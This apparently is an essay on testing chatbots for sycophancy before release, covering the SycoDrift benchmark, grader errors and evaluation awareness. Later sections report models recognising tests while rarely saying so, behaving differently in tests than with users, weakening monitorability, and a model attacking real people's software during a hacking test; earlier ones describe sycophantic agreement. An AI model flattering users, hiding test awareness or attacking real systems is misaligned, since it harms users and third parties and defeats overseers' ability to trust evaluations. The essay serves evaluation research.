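A release test for sycophancy should include situations in which people tend to like a harmful answer. User complaints are a poor source of such cases. To test GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, OpenAI used conversations in which people had flagged factual errors by earlier models. This is a sensible way to find mistakes that users notice, but it misses false answers that pleased them, as some did on Claude.ai. Testers also need to search conversations that users rated highly.

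Meta's SycoDrift uses invented cases instead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from a public collection of 1,000 synthetic people with long conversation histories and kept the 953 whose histories were complete. They tailored each of SycoDrift's 3,298 messages to one of these people, and tested 14 models on the set.

The messages cover five subjects: facts, morals, the user's view of themselves, the user's own work, and the nature of AI. The researchers assigned each message one of seven tactics, such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority. They also varied how much was at stake (two levels) and how open the user seemed to disagreement (three levels). This gives 5 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 210 combinations, with an average of about 16 messages each.

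Without any added profile or conversation, the 14 tested models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from the most open users. A test that included only polite requests for criticism would therefore make most chatbots look much safer than they are with someone who has already decided to stop taking their tablets.

The tactic labels are less reliable. Two language models that had not helped to write the messages checked 210 of them and agreed that the intended tactic was present in 75.7% but was the main tactic in only 23.3%. A developer could use SycoDrift to compare two chatbots on the same messages, but not to work out whether flattery sways a chatbot more than hostility does.

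Because SycoDrift's cases are evenly spread, its score also does not estimate how often a chatbot flatters ordinary users. Results from the difficult conversations that OpenAI uses in many of its tests have the same limitation. To estimate everyday harm, a developer would need to sample real traffic or weight each kind of case by how often it occurs.

### Counting needless contradiction

SycoDrift labels the user's claim in each message as invalid, contested, unverifiable but reasonable, or unverifiable but distorted. It has no label for claims that are simply true. The grader can detect when a chatbot wrongly challenges a valid claim, but the main score measures only the rate of inappropriate agreement, so a chatbot that challenged every claim would get a perfect score.

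To prevent this, testers could pair each false claim with a similar true one. For example, one user might say they can stop taking blood pressure tablets because they feel fine, and another might say they can stop taking antibiotics because they have finished the ten-day course. Suppose one chatbot agrees with 10% of the false claims and contradicts 30% of the true ones, while another agrees with 14% of the false claims and contradicts 3% of the true ones. A test of false claims alone would favour the first chatbot, although the second would serve many people better. OpenAI similarly reports on both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. It says GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings.

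### Running long conversations

SycoDrift grades one answer per message, though the researchers sometimes placed a profile or a pre-written conversation before the message. Every chatbot gets the same text, so differences between scores are easy to interpret. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points, but by only 3.9 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message. Developers should therefore test a chatbot with its memory arranged as it will be in the product.

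The simulated users in OpenAI's mental health tests respond to each of the chatbot's answers, so the tests can show how those answers change the conversation, which pre-written text can't. If the chatbot gives way slightly on one turn, a simulated user can ask for more on the next, as a real user might. The tests also check every message the chatbot writes for policy violations, not only the last.

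The result is the share of messages that follow OpenAI's policies. This measure can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 99% of messages are safe and violations occur independently, about 18% of 20-message conversations will contain at least one violation. Violations probably cluster in practice, so the true figure could be lower. Developers should still report the share of conversations with a serious failure as well as the share of safe messages.

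### Checking the grader against people

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched human labels on 92–93% of examples in two checks. In the first, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers independently, then discussed disagreements before finalising their labels. In the second, five experts agreed on labels for 99 examples that the researchers had kept out of the grader's instructions. The margins of error are about three points for the first check and five for the second. The first check also mostly shows that the grader applies the standard its designers intended.

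Overall agreement doesn't show which way the errors go. Let $h$ be the true rate of inappropriate agreement, $s$ the share of bad answers the grader catches, and $f$ the share of good answers it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$m = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

If $s$ were 92% and $f$ 8%, a chatbot that never agreed inappropriately would still score 8%. But one of the 14 models scored only 0.18% without added context, so the grader can have wrongly flagged at most 0.18% of that model's answers. The grader's mistakes must be concentrated in other answers, probably borderline ones, which a less decisive chatbot gives more often.

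If two chatbots have the same $s$ and $f$, these errors mostly cancel, and the measured difference between them is

$$m_1 - m_2 = (s-f)(h_1-h_2)$$

With the figures above, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8.4. But if one chatbot has learned to leave out risks instead of openly endorsing a bad plan, the grader may miss more of its bad answers, and the more sycophantic chatbot can then get the better score. Developers should have people label a sample of answers from each new model before relying on a comparison.

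Graders can also reward harmless-looking features that have little to do with quality. OpenAI found that longer answers can score higher on its health tests because they have more chances to satisfy the written criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 on the version for clinicians. This lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7 out of 100. The adjustment corrects only for length, a bias that someone had thought to look for.

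### Harm that takes weeks

Conversations with simulated users can quickly show whether a chatbot encourages dependence, but not whether a real person will become dependent on it and, for example, neglect their friends over a month of use. A short test with volunteers could miss this harm too. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's liking for friendly chatbots faded while their attachment grew.

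Development schedules leave little time for longer trials. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks on average. A four-week trial before each update would take up much of that time and would still be too small to detect rare crises. A company could instead run an A/B test for several months and track harm as well as approval, but users would be exposed to any harm while the company waited for the result.

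### Models that suspect a test

Release tests are also only informative if a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with users. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its brief evaluation were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI suggests that if a model reasons about how it will be graded, the test should be treated much like one whose questions the model saw in training.

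Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from the institute's pre-release testing that many of the properties that let overseers catch a model's misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

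Models that suspect they are being tested don't always score better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose changed it substantially in the opposite direction. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

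These experiments concern models carrying out tasks, but a similar problem could affect conversations. A chatbot that recognises a test of sycophancy might correct a user it would otherwise flatter, while one that mistakes the test for a measure of empathy might validate the user more than usual. In either case, the score would not show how the chatbot treats real users who want advice.

Bad results still deserve attention. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an Anthropic model that had tried to attack real people's software during a hacking test. In repeat simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour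 as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest some caution about how often it would occur in real use.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had GPT-6 Astra write a new ending. The model's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of these cases, far below the rate in Apollo's tests but above the 0.76% in the original traffic. When a language model was asked to pick the real transcript from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

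The same method could test sycophancy. A developer would take past conversations in which consenting users asked for advice, have the new chatbot write the next answer, and grade it against a separate standard. The setting would be realistic, but the test would stop after one answer, before the user had replied or acted on it.
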